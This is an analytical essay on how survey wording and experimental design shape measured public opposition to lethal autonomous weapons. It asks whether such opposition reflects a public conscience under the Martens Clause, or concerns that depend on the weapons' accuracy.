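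Horowitz reports that support rose significantly when the question presented the weapons in a positive light. Carpenter emphasises that 50% remained opposed even after Horowitz had asked them to assume that the weapons were necessary and effective. If both are right, and the 50% is a share of everyone who answered, support could have reached 50% at most, and the increase must have come from people who would otherwise have been unsure. Opposition would hardly have changed, so the result would be weaker than "opposition is contextual" suggests. But Carpenter does not say which version of the question the 50% comes from, or whether it leaves out the unsure, so the comparison with the baseline is uncertain.

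### Leading questions

Carpenter's first complaint was that Horowitz had told respondents what to assume. A pollster who described autonomous weapons malfunctioning, turning on their owners or slaughtering civilians would get more opposition, and Carpenter expected that Horowitz would be the first to object to that wording. In Carpenter's view, the best evidence of what people think is the answer they give before hearing any arguments, together with their own explanation of it.

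Horowitz replied that nearly every question frames the issue, including Carpenter's. People also form their views on foreign policy while politicians, officials and campaigners argue about it, so a survey that includes an argument may better reflect the conditions in which opinion affects policy.

Horowitz is right that no question is free of framing, but some frames sway answers more than others. Telling people that a weapon fires without a human in the loop defines the weapon, while telling them that it will protect their troops argues for it. Wording can also encourage answers against autonomous weapons. In *New Poll*, a press release from Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco reports that 75% of Americans agreed that lethal decisions in war should involve "meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI, but the word "meaningful" makes that statement hard to disagree with.

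Carpenter later studied the same problem with Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College. They repeated a 2017 experiment by Sagan and Valentino about an imaginary war with Iran, in which respondents had to choose between two options. The United States could bomb an Iranian city, killing 100,000 civilians, or continue a ground war that would kill 20,000 American troops. OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* describes how 2,500 Americans answered different versions:

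- 57% leaned towards the strike when they had to choose between the two.
- 46% supported it when the survey first asked them whether attacking civilians is wrong.
- 34% chose it when they could say in their own words what they would do as president.

Nearly half of the people who answered in their own words rejected both options and suggested alternatives such as withdrawing or negotiating. Carpenter and Montgomery inferred that the forced choice had exaggerated support for war crimes. That is a fair criticism of the original question. But if nearly half rejected both options, only about a fifth can have chosen the ground war, so most people who accepted the choice still preferred the strike.

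The 46% supports Horowitz more than Carpenter, because a question about ethics just before the scenario is also a prompt, and it moved the result by 11 points toward the view that Carpenter attributes to conscience. The argument that reminding people of a moral principle helps them consult their conscience, while mentioning a military benefit distracts them from it, assumes a view of conscience that a supporter of the weapons might not accept.

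Scenarios can also affect how people understand the rules. In *Breaking Bad*, Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen (2020) found that asking Americans for their preferences about war crimes worsened their understanding of the country's legal and ethical obligations. According to UMass Amherst, people in the study who had already considered the Iran story were much more likely to say that bombing civilians is legal than people who answered the legal question first. A pollster who wants to know what people think is right should therefore ask that before presenting any scenario.

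### Testing only the case in favour

Carpenter also objected that all of Horowitz's conditions came from arguments for autonomous weapons. Respondents to the 2013 survey had worried about civilian deaths, malfunctions and wars becoming more likely, but Horowitz tested none of these concerns. Carpenter cited two studies in support. Brian Rathbun and Rachel Stein repeated the nuclear experiment with questions about harm to enemy civilians, and found that people's willingness to use nuclear weapons depended greatly on how many civilians would suffer. Sarah Kreps found that polls on drone strikes had inflated support by treating the strikes as legal and effective, and that support fell when she removed those assumptions.

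Horowitz denied that the experiment was biased, noting that some respondents had read that autonomous weapons were no more effective than other weapons. No version described them as worse, because Carpenter had already shown that the public was opposed, and Horowitz expected bad news to increase the opposition. The aim was to find out how firm that opposition was. If people had stayed opposed after reading the best case for the weapons, that would have been especially strong evidence of public opposition.

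This is a sound reason to test favourable scenarios, but "no more effective" is not a drawback, so Carpenter described the design correctly. The design can show that support can rise, but not what people would think after hearing both sides, which is closer to what happens in a public debate.

In 2025, Sagan and Valentino paired arguments for using nuclear weapons with arguments against. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that counter-arguments largely cancelled the effect of most messages. One exception was the warning that American use would encourage other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, which still reduced support. Legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects.

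If autonomous weapons are similar, Horowitz's one-sided versions overstate how far a real debate would move opinion. The moral arguments' weak effect gives Carpenter little support, but it does not show that people ignore morality. Sagan and Valentino found that a message's influence depends partly on its novelty, and most Americans already know there are moral objections to nuclear weapons. Hearing those objections again may not change their opinions, even if they care a great deal about them.

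### Answers without a settled view, and dislike of all weapons

Horowitz also doubted baseline questions because few Americans follow the issue, so many answers may be non-attitudes, meaning they don't reflect formed opinions. Asking people to explain their answers doesn't solve this, since people with unformed opinions may give different explanations from one day to the next.

National totals can remain steady while individuals answer almost at random, so the similarity between Horowitz's baseline and Gallup's result ten years later does not rule out non-attitudes. If half the public flipped a coin each time, the national figure would barely change. To detect non-attitudes, pollsters have to ask the same people the same question twice, some months apart, which the main polls on autonomous weapons do not appear to have done.

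The other doubt was that baseline answers mix dislike of autonomy with dislike of weapons in general. Researchers can separate the two by asking about weapons that differ only in how much the machine decides.

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, three lethal and three not. In each set, the AI advised a person, acted with a person in the loop, or acted alone. Support was lower for the lethal uses and fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Because support differed among the three lethal uses, autonomy evidently adds to the objection beyond a general dislike of weapons.

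In an earlier study, people's reasons also changed with the question. Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos asked participants about arming the Predator, a remotely controlled drone, and then about a version that would select its own targets. Millar and Moon recount that some people supported the drone for practical reasons, such as keeping soldiers safe, but rejected the autonomous version on the principle that humans should always make life-and-death decisions. Everyone answered the questions in the same order, so the contrast between them may have encouraged the change.

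### Rivals

In a lecture reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said that people's moral qualms go away when they hear that adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology. Other surveys found effects in the same direction, but smaller than this suggests.

In August 2018 Brookings, a Washington think tank, asked 2,000 adult internet users in the United States whether AI technologies should be developed for warfare. 30% said yes, 39% said no and 32% were unsure. Brookings also asked whether they should be developed "if we know adversaries already are developing them", and 45% said yes, 25% said no and 30% were unsure. The unsure share hardly changed, so the added support came, on balance, from opponents. The share answering "definitely no" fell from 27% to 16%.

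Brookings asked about AI in warfare generally, which includes much besides autonomous weapons. Its respondents also answered both questions, and some may have taken the added condition as a hint to reconsider. Gallup's 2025 survey of 3,128 adults asked about autonomous weapons, and support rose 14 points in the scenario where rivals moved first, compared with 15 in the Brookings poll. Axios reports that strong support rose 13 points to 25%, about doubling.

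*AI on the Battlefield* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) reports an experiment on 2,500 Americans. Support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when respondents were told that rivals were already developing them, and also when they were told that allies were. The researchers conclude that concern for security can override opposition to the weapons. Fear cannot easily explain the result for allies, though, because an ally's weapons do not threaten the United States. Some respondents may have taken the news as a sign that the weapons were normal, or that someone would build them anyway.

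Competition from other countries affected support for national development but not support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. These results can be compatible, because a treaty would bind the rivals too. The effect of rivals on answers about national development therefore does not show that answers about a treaty are unreliable.

The table shows how far the answers moved in the experiments and surveys that report figures for more than one version.

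| Survey | What respondents could support | Support in the first version | Change to the question | Support after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press and colleagues | A nuclear strike over a conventional one | About 20% | Conventional strike less likely to work (70%, not 90%) | Just over 50% |
| OpenGlobalRights | Bombing an Iranian city | 57% | Ethics question first | 46% |
| OpenGlobalRights | Bombing an Iranian city | 57% | Answer in own words | 34% |
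| Brookings | Developing AI for warfare | 30% | Adversaries already developing it | 45% |
| Gallup | US development of autonomous weapons | 39% | Other countries develop them first | 53% |

### Questions about a use and questions about the weapon

Millar and Moon think much of this research uses the wrong kind of question. They distinguish questions about a technology's nature from questions about its uses. "Should your government develop and use autonomous weapon systems?" is about the technology's nature. Adding "to guard against terrorism" makes it about a use.

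People can answer the longer question without thinking about the weapon. Millar and Moon illustrate this by replacing autonomous weapons with "phased cyclotrons". Few respondents would know what those are, but anyone with a view on terrorism could still say yes or no. The stated purpose can also turn people against a weapon. If the purpose were to kill terrorists' relatives, most people would presumably say no, whatever the means.

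Real polls have also confused support for a weapon's purpose with support for the weapon. In 2012 the Washington Post and ABC News asked whether people approved of using drones "against terrorist suspects overseas", and the newspaper later ran an analysis headlined "The American Public Loves Drones". Millar and Moon reply that the poll showed support for eliminating terrorist suspects. Similarly, people who approved of autonomous weapons in Horowitz's protective versions may have been approving of protecting troops, which many other weapons also do.

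They make an exception for features that set a technology apart. An autonomous weapon can find and kill targets without a person's involvement, so a question about that ability does concern the weapon. They also defend part of Horowitz's experiment against Carpenter, because the claim that a weapon is more effective than every alternative is specific to that weapon and matters morally to anyone who judges weapons by their consequences.

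Millar and Moon doubt that asking about two technologies with the same purpose would help. People might give the same answer twice because the purpose matters most to them, or different answers just because the questions differ. A survey experiment deals with the second problem because each person sees only one version. The first possibility is not a problem, because if people were equally willing to use autonomous weapons and remotely controlled drones to protect a base, this would be good evidence that autonomy makes little difference to them for that use.

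Respondents asked about a weapon's nature may picture a robot from a film if they get no explanation, a risk Millar and Moon call "Terminator bias". A short, plain description, like the one in Carpenter's 2013 question, reduces this risk.

Another bias from moral psychology is moral emotional priming, in which anger or disgust makes people judge more harshly. In one experiment, people who had watched a video of a bully beating a teenager wanted harsher punishment for an unrelated act of negligence. A question that mentions terrorists or dying soldiers may similarly make respondents want revenge and so approve of any weapon. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* notes that American experiments often feature "terrorist" targets and may therefore overestimate approval.

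The second is anthropomorphic framing, which leads people to treat a machine as if it were a person. Kate Darling asked people to crush a small bug-like robot with a mallet, and they hesitated longer if they had first heard a story about it. Calling an autonomous weapon a protector could win it sympathy in the same way. Millar and Moon see a similar risk in a 2007 survey by Moshkina and Arkin, which asked whether a human soldier may kill, then whether a robot acting as the soldier's extension may, and finally whether an autonomous robot may. By the third question, respondents could be thinking of the robot as a kind of soldier.

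Nobody has shown that these effects are large in polls on weapons, and Millar and Moon say that more research is needed. Their list is still useful for reading polls, because the biases push answers in different directions. Robots in films probably increase opposition, while anger at an enemy and a sympathetic robot probably increase support. Millar and Moon also acknowledge that their own survey for the Open Roboethics initiative asked for reasons for and against the weapons before asking whether countries should develop or use them, which may have affected the last answer.

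### One belief, three questions

Suppose someone believes that a machine should not decide to kill a person unless nothing else would save lives. The table shows how this person would answer three questions about autonomous weapons.

| Wording | Question | Answer | What the answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Do you approve of your country using autonomous weapons in war? | No | The person is against the weapons as a general matter | The person would object in every case |
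| Necessity | Would you approve if they were the only way to save soldiers under attack? | Yes | The person accepts them when there is no alternative | The person is in favour of the weapons |
| Harm | Would you approve if they killed more civilians than weapons under human control? | No | The person rejects them when they do more harm | The person objects to autonomy, since any weapon that killed more civilians might get the same answer |

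The belief stays the same, and only the circumstances in the question change. The results of a whole poll can also change with the wording while people's beliefs stay the same. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 35 reject autonomous weapons in all circumstances, 20 hold the belief above, 25 accept the weapons unless they kill more civilians, and 10 accept them regardless. The last 10 have no view and go along with whatever the question suggests.

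On the neutral question, 55 people would be opposed, 35 in favour and 10 unsure. On the necessity question, 35 would be opposed and 65 in favour, and on the harm question, 90 would be opposed and 10 in favour. Opposition would range from 35 to 90 even though none of the 90 people who gave a view on the neutral question had changed it. A manufacturer could truthfully report that 65% would approve of the weapons to save soldiers, and a campaigner that 90% would reject them if they killed more civilians.

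Of the three results, the 35 who refuse even in the necessity case best measure unconditional opposition. The 55 are a fair measure of how people lean. The 90 mostly measure concern for civilians, unless the pollster also asks how many would reject a human-controlled weapon that did the same harm.

### Malleable answers and conscience

Carpenter's deepest objection is that the experiment did not measure conscience at all. The objection rests on the idea that a conscience exists to resist temptation. Under the laws of war, commanders must weigh military necessity against humanity. In a comment on Horowitz's reply, Carpenter wrote that the experiment had given people only military necessity to consider and had in effect asked them to "turn their consciences off".

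Horowitz replied that the article tested whether context changes opinion and never claimed to measure the public conscience. This answers the charge but does not undermine the conclusion about the Martens Clause, which depends only on how campaigners use polls. If they cite a majority against the weapons as evidence of conscience, it is fair to point out that the majority depends on how the issue is presented.

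The example of the 100 people partly supports Carpenter. People with a settled conscience can still change their answers, because many moral rules have exceptions and different questions involve different exceptions. Answers that change with the wording are therefore not evidence that people have no moral view of autonomous weapons.

On Carpenter's own account, however, the baseline figure is the wrong one to cite. If conscience means resisting temptation, opposition should be measured where the temptation is strongest. By Carpenter's reckoning, 50% of Horowitz's respondents still opposed the weapons in that case. In Gallup's scenario with rivals, 53% supported developing them, so at most 47% were opposed. A government should take opposition from about half of Americans seriously, but one would expect a good deal more if public conscience dictated it. Horowitz's "too early" seems a fair description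 of that evidence.

If researchers treat every move towards support as temptation and every move towards opposition as conscience, no survey could count against the claim that conscience forbids the weapons. Carpenter partly avoids this problem by accepting that some reasons for supporting the weapons are moral, such as the belief that they would protect civilians better than soldiers do. To tell moral reasons from temptation, a researcher would have to ask the people who changed their answers why they did so.

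The effect of rivals on people's answers is the clearest case of temptation in this research. Another country's decision to build a weapon does not make it less wrong to delegate killing to a machine, though it may give people a reason to do it anyway. Someone who would give up the weapons if others did may think them wrong, or only dangerous when others have them. Either way, that person prefers a rule that binds everyone. This preference is a reason for states to negotiate such a rule, but only weak evidence that one already exists.

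## Do people object to autonomous killing itself or to its expected results?

Some people oppose autonomous weapons because they expect them to hit the wrong targets. Others think a machine should not decide to kill anyone, however accurate it is. Researchers call the first objection contingent, because better technology could remove it, and the second non-contingent. A poll that asks only whether people support or oppose the weapons counts both groups together.

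Some objections can be either to autonomous killing itself or to its expected results. *Algorithmic Aversion?* gives responsibility as an example. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills civilians by mistake and nobody could have foreseen it. If the worry is that nobody will answer for the deaths, a law that makes the commander liable would resolve it. If the worry is that it is unjust to punish a commander for something unforeseeable, and pointless to punish a machine, neither a law nor an upgrade to the weapon would help.

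### Why the difference matters for the Martens Clause

The Martens Clause applies where no treaty does, and existing law already deals with much of the concern about accuracy. Armies may not lawfully use a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, whether a person or a machine picks the targets. Public conscience adds little to that rule. It could add something in the case Mauri describes, where an autonomous weapon obeys every rule and the only objection left is the non-contingent one that no person decided to kill.

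An objection to a weapon's expected results is weak ground for a permanent ban. If people reject a weapon because it makes too many mistakes, their objection lapses once it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Such an objection could justify a moratorium, or a rule that armies may not use the weapon until it passes a test. A permanent ban might still be prudent if nobody could trust the tests, but the case for it would rest on the difficulty of testing the weapon rather than on a belief that it is wrong in itself.

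Objections based on a weapon's expected results can still be moral, since few reasons for opposing a weapon are more moral than wanting to spare civilians. An opinion can therefore come from conscience even if new facts would change it.

### Four ways of reasoning about a new weapon

In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) distinguish two properties of an opinion. One is moral conviction, the sense that the issue is a matter of right and wrong, not of preference or calculation. The other is whether the person is concerned with what the weapon inherently is or with what happens when armies use it. Combining the two gives four categories. The 2020 version of the paper named four types of reaction, which fit the two dimensions as follows, with an example of each.

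| | Concern with the weapon's nature | Concern with results |
|---|---|---|
| **With moral conviction** | Moral instinct: a machine must never decide to kill a person | Moral outcome: these weapons would kill too many civilians |
| **Without moral conviction** | Technology sceptic: computers and weapons are a bad combination | Operational outcome: these weapons would not win battles |

Horowitz and Maxey argue that the stability of an opinion depends on both dimensions. Someone with a moral instinct against the weapons has little reason to change their mind, however much the technology improves. A technology sceptic may be just as hard to persuade, but a general distrust of computers is not a dictate of conscience. People in the moral outcome category are the most interesting for the clause, because their concern with right and wrong would lead them to support the weapons if they turned out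 to spare civilians.

Horowitz and Maxey tested the scheme in two waves of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. They found that moral conviction was common, that opponents reasoned in different ways, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. These findings partly support both sides of the earlier dispute over wording, in which Carpenter argued that opposition is largely moral and Horowitz that it can change. Both can be true if much of the moral concern is about results.

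### What happens when the machine makes fewer mistakes

Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka of Charles University in Prague tested the two kinds of objection against each other in the main experiment of *Algorithmic Aversion?*. In June 2022, 999 respondents read that their country had joined a UN-mandated force against the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. The force had learned of a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander could strike the camp with either of two drones. A human pilot would choose the target for one, and a computer program would for the other. Both drones would keep the UN troops out of danger but might mistake civilians for insurgents. Respondents then said which drone they wanted the commander to use.

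Someone who cares only about results should choose the drone that makes fewer mistakes and have no preference if the two are equally accurate, while someone who believes that a machine must not decide to kill should always choose the piloted drone. Each respondent read one of the five versions in the table, assigned at random.

| Version | Respondents | Added information | Chose the autonomous drone |
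|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 216 | None | 7% |
| Equal risk | 202 | Both drones equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents | About 13% |
| Equal risk and responsibility | 189 | The same, and officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths | About 16% |
| Unequal risk | 188 | Piloted drone somewhat more likely to make the mistake | About 61% |
| Highly unequal risk | 204 | Piloted drone much more likely to make the mistake | About 66% |

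The researchers report the differences between versions as odds ratios, which can be converted to approximate percentages. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone are the share who chose it divided by the share who did not. In the control version, the odds were 0.07 ÷ 0.93, or about 0.075. At equal risk they were 2.011 times as high, or about 0.151, which means about 13% chose the autonomous drone (0.151 ÷ 1.151). The odds at unequal risk were 10.24 times those at equal risk, by far the largest change in the experiment.

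When the risk to civilians was equal, about 87% preferred the piloted drone. People who cared only about accuracy would have had no reason to favor it so heavily, so most respondents seem to have had some preference for a human decision. But for many of them the preference was weak, since a majority chose the autonomous drone once the piloted one was even modestly more dangerous to civilians. A much larger difference in risk increased that majority by only about five points, which chance could explain.

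The versions went to random groups, so their results can be combined to roughly describe the whole sample, assuming that nobody who accepts the autonomous drone at equal risk would reject it when it is safer. About 13% would choose the machine without any gain in accuracy. Nearly half preferred a pilot but would choose the machine for a modest gain. About a third wanted a pilot even after reading that this would put many more civilians at risk. The remaining 5% either needed a larger gain or reflect chance differences between the groups.

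That third is the best estimate so far of how many Americans object to autonomous killing itself, but it may include people who doubted the figures or did not take them in, since the researchers kept respondents who could not correctly recall the stated risk. With about 200 people in each version, the estimate could also be off by six or seven points either way.

The design may also hide opposition, because people who answered that they wanted neither drone still had to choose one. Someone who thought the strike was wrong might have picked the safer drone as the lesser evil, so the 66% who chose the autonomous drone may not all have approved of it. Carpenter and Montgomery made the same criticism of the experiment on bombing Iran.

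Horowitz's 2015 experiments offered Americans a benefit to their own troops, and Carpenter objected that this tempted people away from their conscience. In the drone experiment, the troops were safe either way, and the only possible gain was the safety of Nigerian civilians. Respondents who switched to the autonomous drone for that reason showed the concern for everyone affected that Carpenter's account seems to require. If the accuracy figures had been real, conscience would have given people a reason to support the weapon.

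### What people assume about accuracy

Most polls include no information about how accurate an autonomous weapon is, so respondents have to make their own assumption. The Prague researchers measured that assumption by giving the control version to a separate sample of 300 Americans. On average, they estimated the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Respondents who rated the autonomous drone's accuracy more favourably were more likely to choose it, but those who thought the two drones were about equally risky still tended to choose the piloted one.

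Both estimates are high. The researchers based the risks in their scenarios partly on data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which suggest that about one in eight people killed in American drone strikes is a civilian. The two measures are not the same, but the gap suggests that many respondents misjudged how often drone strikes go wrong.

Respondents' written comments are consistent with the estimates. Most people in the control version who chose the piloted drone gave reasons related to mistakes. One wrote, "I don't believe AI is advanced enough to properly distinguish between targets yet." This objection is contingent, since "yet" implies that the writer expects the technology to improve. Others objected on principle, including one who thought that killing "needs to be done by human hands".

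One commenter expected an autonomous drone to kill more civilians than a drone under a person "that can make the moral choice not to fire". In this view, the pilot's conscience prevents the mistake, so the comment fits neither category. Many people may think this way, and a survey that makes them choose between principle and results would misdescribe them. Learning a machine's error rate could also change their moral view, not just their estimate of civilian deaths, because they valued the human decision partly for what it prevents.

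Majority opposition in an ordinary poll therefore partly reflects a prediction about how the weapons will perform, which may be right or wrong. *Algorithmic Aversion?* notes that machine-learning systems make unforeseen mistakes, and that highly automated Patriot air-defence batteries have mistaken friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. Target recognition may improve, but this is not guaranteed, and it is not irrational for the public to expect errors.

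### A dislike of algorithms in general

The preference for a human pilot when the risks are equal looks like a moral objection to machines that kill, but it could also come from a broader reluctance to let software decide, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. People often choose human advice over an algorithm's even when the algorithm does better, and they forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's. Patients, for example, tend to think a computer cannot take account of their unique circumstances.

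If that is what the experiment measured, the 87% are mostly what Horowitz and Maxey call technology sceptics, and their preference is little evidence of the dictates of conscience. Researchers could test this by asking the same respondents to choose between a person and a program for a decision without lethal consequences, such as which supply route a convoy should take. If they preferred the person by the same margin, killing would not be the reason for their preference.

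The choice may also depend on who the target is. Peace Research Center Prague suggested that "terrorist" targets may have inflated approval in American experiments, and the targets in the drone scenario were insurgents. *Mind over Metal*, a preregistered study by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, tested this in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. It varied what respondents read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist organisation or a hostile country.

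The identity of the enemy made no significant difference, so the suspicion about terrorist targets now looks weaker. Information about risk had a similar effect in all four countries, although Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. Sensitivity to accuracy is evidently not limited to Americans. Because the clause concerns humanity at large, a pattern found in four very different countries is better evidence than a result from one country.

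### Responsibility and dignity

Critics of autonomous weapons often make two arguments that do not depend on accuracy alone. One is that nobody would be responsible for wrongful deaths. The other is that death by algorithm violates human dignity because it treats a person as a data point. The Prague researchers tested both, and neither influenced people's choices as much as the risk to civilians did.

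To test whether responsibility mattered, they added a statement to the equal-risk version that officers in the chain of command would have to minimise the risk and would answer for unlawful deaths. The autonomous drone's share rose from about 13% to about 16%, a difference well within what chance could produce, and a repeat with a larger sample also found no effect. Only eight of the 216 people in the control version mentioned responsibility unprompted.

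When another sample of 1,037 Americans were asked directly, 57% said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by the autonomous drone, and 55% said the same of moral responsibility. But people who saw this problem were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone than people who did not.

The result is more informative about one version of the worry than the other. Naming an accountable officer addresses the fear that everyone will escape punishment, but it doesn't help people who think it unjust to blame an officer for the machine's choice, and may strengthen their objection. An experiment would have to measure that belief separately to show how common it is. The same three researchers had already studied responsibility in a 2022 experiment, *Autonomous Weapons and Ethical Judgments*, so lack of interest in the question does not explain the later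 null result.

To measure concern about dignity, the researchers surveyed the original respondents again a month later, and 836 of the 999 answered. Respondents rated two statements, that even terrorists deserve dignified treatment and that only humans should be allowed to kill humans. They also read about a prison system planning to introduce an autonomous execution machine, and said whether it would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. Each person's score was the average of the three answers.

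People with higher scores were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. This link weakened in the two versions where the autonomous drone was safer. The researchers interpret this as people setting aside their concern to protect civilians. That is plausible, but each version had only about 170 people left in the follow-up, so a modest link could have gone undetected. The overall link is also fragile, since it disappears when the researchers weight the sample to match the American population.

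The word "dignity" may be part of the difficulty. In the sample of 1,037, 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a pilot to do it, but 71% saw no difference in dignity, and none of the written comments used the word. Dignity is the main term experts use for the moral objection, but the public seems to hold the objection without using the term. Horowitz had warned that people find moral attitudes hard to put into words, so the word's absence doesn't necessarily mean that people lack the concern.

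The comparison may also have been unfavourable to the dignity argument because both options were drones. A person targeted by a piloted drone cannot appeal to the attacker's humanity any more easily than a person targeted by an autonomous one, so respondents who saw no difference may have thought that both deaths were undignified. Comparing an autonomous drone with a soldier on the ground, who can accept a surrender, would have made the contrast clearer.

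Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, considers whether the technology changes how the public sees the people it kills. Lushenko distinguishes animalistic dehumanisation, which likens people to animals and works through contempt and disgust, from mechanistic dehumanisation, which reduces them to objects or data and produces indifference. Either could make people more willing to support an attack.

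Lushenko and co-authors have run an experiment on this question with Americans and Israelis. It varies how words and pictures present the target of a strike, and whether an operator or a machine makes the decision. They expected images to matter more than words, but Lushenko's description of the experiment gives no results. In their earlier experiments on American drone strikes, support was highest among respondents who were given no information about the target's skin colour, sex or location.

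If that finding carries over, experiments with anonymous "insurgents" overstate how readily people would accept an autonomous strike on someone they knew more about. Public support would also be harder to use as evidence, since people who accept a weapon because it makes its victims seem abstract have not considered those deaths and judged them justified.

### From a general principle to a particular weapon

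Someone can hold a principle against killing by machines and still accept a particular system. In a January 2026 survey of nine countries, Jungherr and colleagues found that fully autonomous lethal force was the least acceptable of six military uses of AI. They also asked how strongly people agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable.

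Respondents rated how appropriate each use was on a scale from 1 to 7. The autonomous lethal use was an AI-controlled defence system that detects and destroys enemy units by itself. Its mean rating was below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89. In one place the researchers mistakenly give the midpoint as 3.5, which would put the British rating above it.

A mean near 4 could reflect lukewarm opinions or a split between supporters and opponents. Still, the result is surprising given the 2020–21 Ipsos survey, in which majorities in Britain, the United States and China opposed the weapons. The wording probably explains part of the difference. Jungherr and colleagues described a defensive system and "enemy units", which respondents could take to mean tanks or drones, while Ipsos asked about weapons that attack targets in war. Opinion may also have changed in the five years between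 the surveys.

Taken literally, the statement that machines should "never" make such decisions rules out a system that destroys enemy units by itself, but some people who agreed with it may have made an exception for defence. Others may have agreed because moral statements are easy to agree with. Agreement with each of the three statements counted as opposition, so people who tend to agree with statements in general would have scored as principled opponents.

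Principled opposition predicted how people rated the autonomous system. Jungherr and colleagues used standardised coefficients, which put different attitudes on the same scale so that readers can compare their influence. Zero means no link, and a negative number means that people who held the attitude more strongly gave lower ratings.

| Attitude | Link with rating of the autonomous lethal system | Link with average rating of all six uses |
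|---|---|---|
| Principled opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.17 | −0.02 |
| Belief that AI benefits society | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Belief that AI is risky for society | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The −0.02 is indistinguishable from zero. People who reject killing by machines were about as willing as others to accept AI in the armed forces generally, but they objected where the principle applies. This supports the view that the principle is a real belief, since a mere dislike of war or of computers should have lowered the ratings of all six uses. The researchers had not planned the analysis of the single item in advance, so it is somewhat weaker evidence than the −0.02. They expect that an offensive weapon would have produced a stronger link, which seems likely, but they have not tested it.

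But even for the autonomous weapon, the belief that AI is good for society mattered about four times as much as the moral principle. That belief was measured with questions on topics such as economic growth and government planning. *AI on the Battlefield* reports a similar pattern among 2,500 Americans, whose support for lethal autonomous weapons rose with their general support for AI and with favourable views of militarism. Many people seem to judge the weapon by their views of AI or armed force, and only partly by their views of machines that kill.

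The third row of the table shows, surprisingly, that people who saw more risk in AI were more accepting of military uses. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that these people may see AI as so powerful that their country cannot do without it. The risks were unemployment, manipulation of voters and loss of control, rather than hitting the wrong target, so the result does not contradict the finding that people care about accuracy. It does show that general fear of AI is a poor measure of opposition to autonomous weapons.

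### How a weapon taboo looks in a survey

Research on other weapons gives some idea of what a firm objection would look like. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, asked 1,046 Americans to compare pairs of strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory during a war with Japan. Each strike had a randomly chosen weapon, a 65% or 95% chance of success, and "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" deaths. Respondents rated each strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval), which let the researchers isolate each feature's effect.

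Cyber weapons were the most acceptable, followed by conventional, cluster, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike scored about 0.91 points lower than a conventional strike with the same chance of success and level of casualties. Going from "some" deaths to "a massive amount" lowered the score by only 0.57 points. When a nuclear strike was likely to succeed and a non-nuclear one had moderate odds, 76% of respondents chose the non-nuclear one.

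The results of a strike also mattered less when the weapon was nuclear. Massive casualties lowered the rating of a conventional strike by about 0.7 points but that of a nuclear strike by only about 0.3. Allison and colleagues infer that people judge such weapons largely by category. Some of the difference may arise because nuclear strikes already had low ratings, which left less room for them to fall.

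Autonomous weapons were not among the options, so a direct comparison with the drone experiment is impossible. Still, aversion to nuclear weapons outweighed large differences in results, whereas a modest difference in accuracy was enough to overcome most people's aversion to the autonomous drone. This suggests that Americans do not treat autonomous weapons as taboo, at least when the alternative is another drone.

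The ranking is less settled than it looks because the design of a survey affects which weapon people rate worst, even among weapons that have been stigmatized for decades. An earlier experiment by Smetana and others found that Americans disliked chemical weapons more than nuclear ones, possibly because they associated chemical weapons with "rogue" states.

Cluster munitions may be a better comparison than nuclear weapons. Using them lowered a strike's rating by only about 0.24 points, and fewer than a third of respondents strongly supported a ban, yet most countries have joined a treaty prohibiting them. A treaty evidently does not require a public taboo in every country, and the United States has not joined this one. Allison and colleagues point out that emerging weapons have not yet faced the long campaigns that helped make chemical and nuclear weapons abhorrent. Today's mild aversion may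 therefore grow stronger, or it may fade as the weapons become familiar, and we cannot determine which from current surveys.

### Where the two explanations agree and where they conflict

As long as people expect autonomous weapons to make more mistakes than soldiers, those who worry about errors and those who think machines must not kill will both object, and a poll can record a large majority without showing how many people hold each view. Their agreement is useful to a government that wants a rule for the weapons of the next few years, because a requirement of human control satisfies both groups without either having to persuade the other.

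If a machine is demonstrably more accurate than a human, people who want to protect civilians have a reason to demand it, while people who object to autonomous killing itself will still reject it. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka conclude in *Algorithmic Aversion?* that regulation may prove unsustainable for this reason. They add that the technology may never become that good, and that part of the aversion does not depend on accuracy. They advise supporters of regulation to combine moral arguments with arguments about accidents, since technical progress could undermine a campaign that relies on accidents alone.

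This is sensible campaign advice, since a combined appeal can bring more people together. But the more reasons a campaign offers, the less people's agreement shows about any one of them, so the resulting majority is harder to interpret as a dictate of conscience.

The main obstacle to deriving a permanent ban from opinion research is the small size of the unconditional group. In the drone experiment it was about a third. In the 2018 Ipsos survey, about 40% of all respondents chose the statement that machines should not be allowed to kill, but choosing it did not require them to accept more civilian deaths. These are substantial minorities, and some of their members may be right, but a dictate of the public conscience presumably needs support from more of the public.

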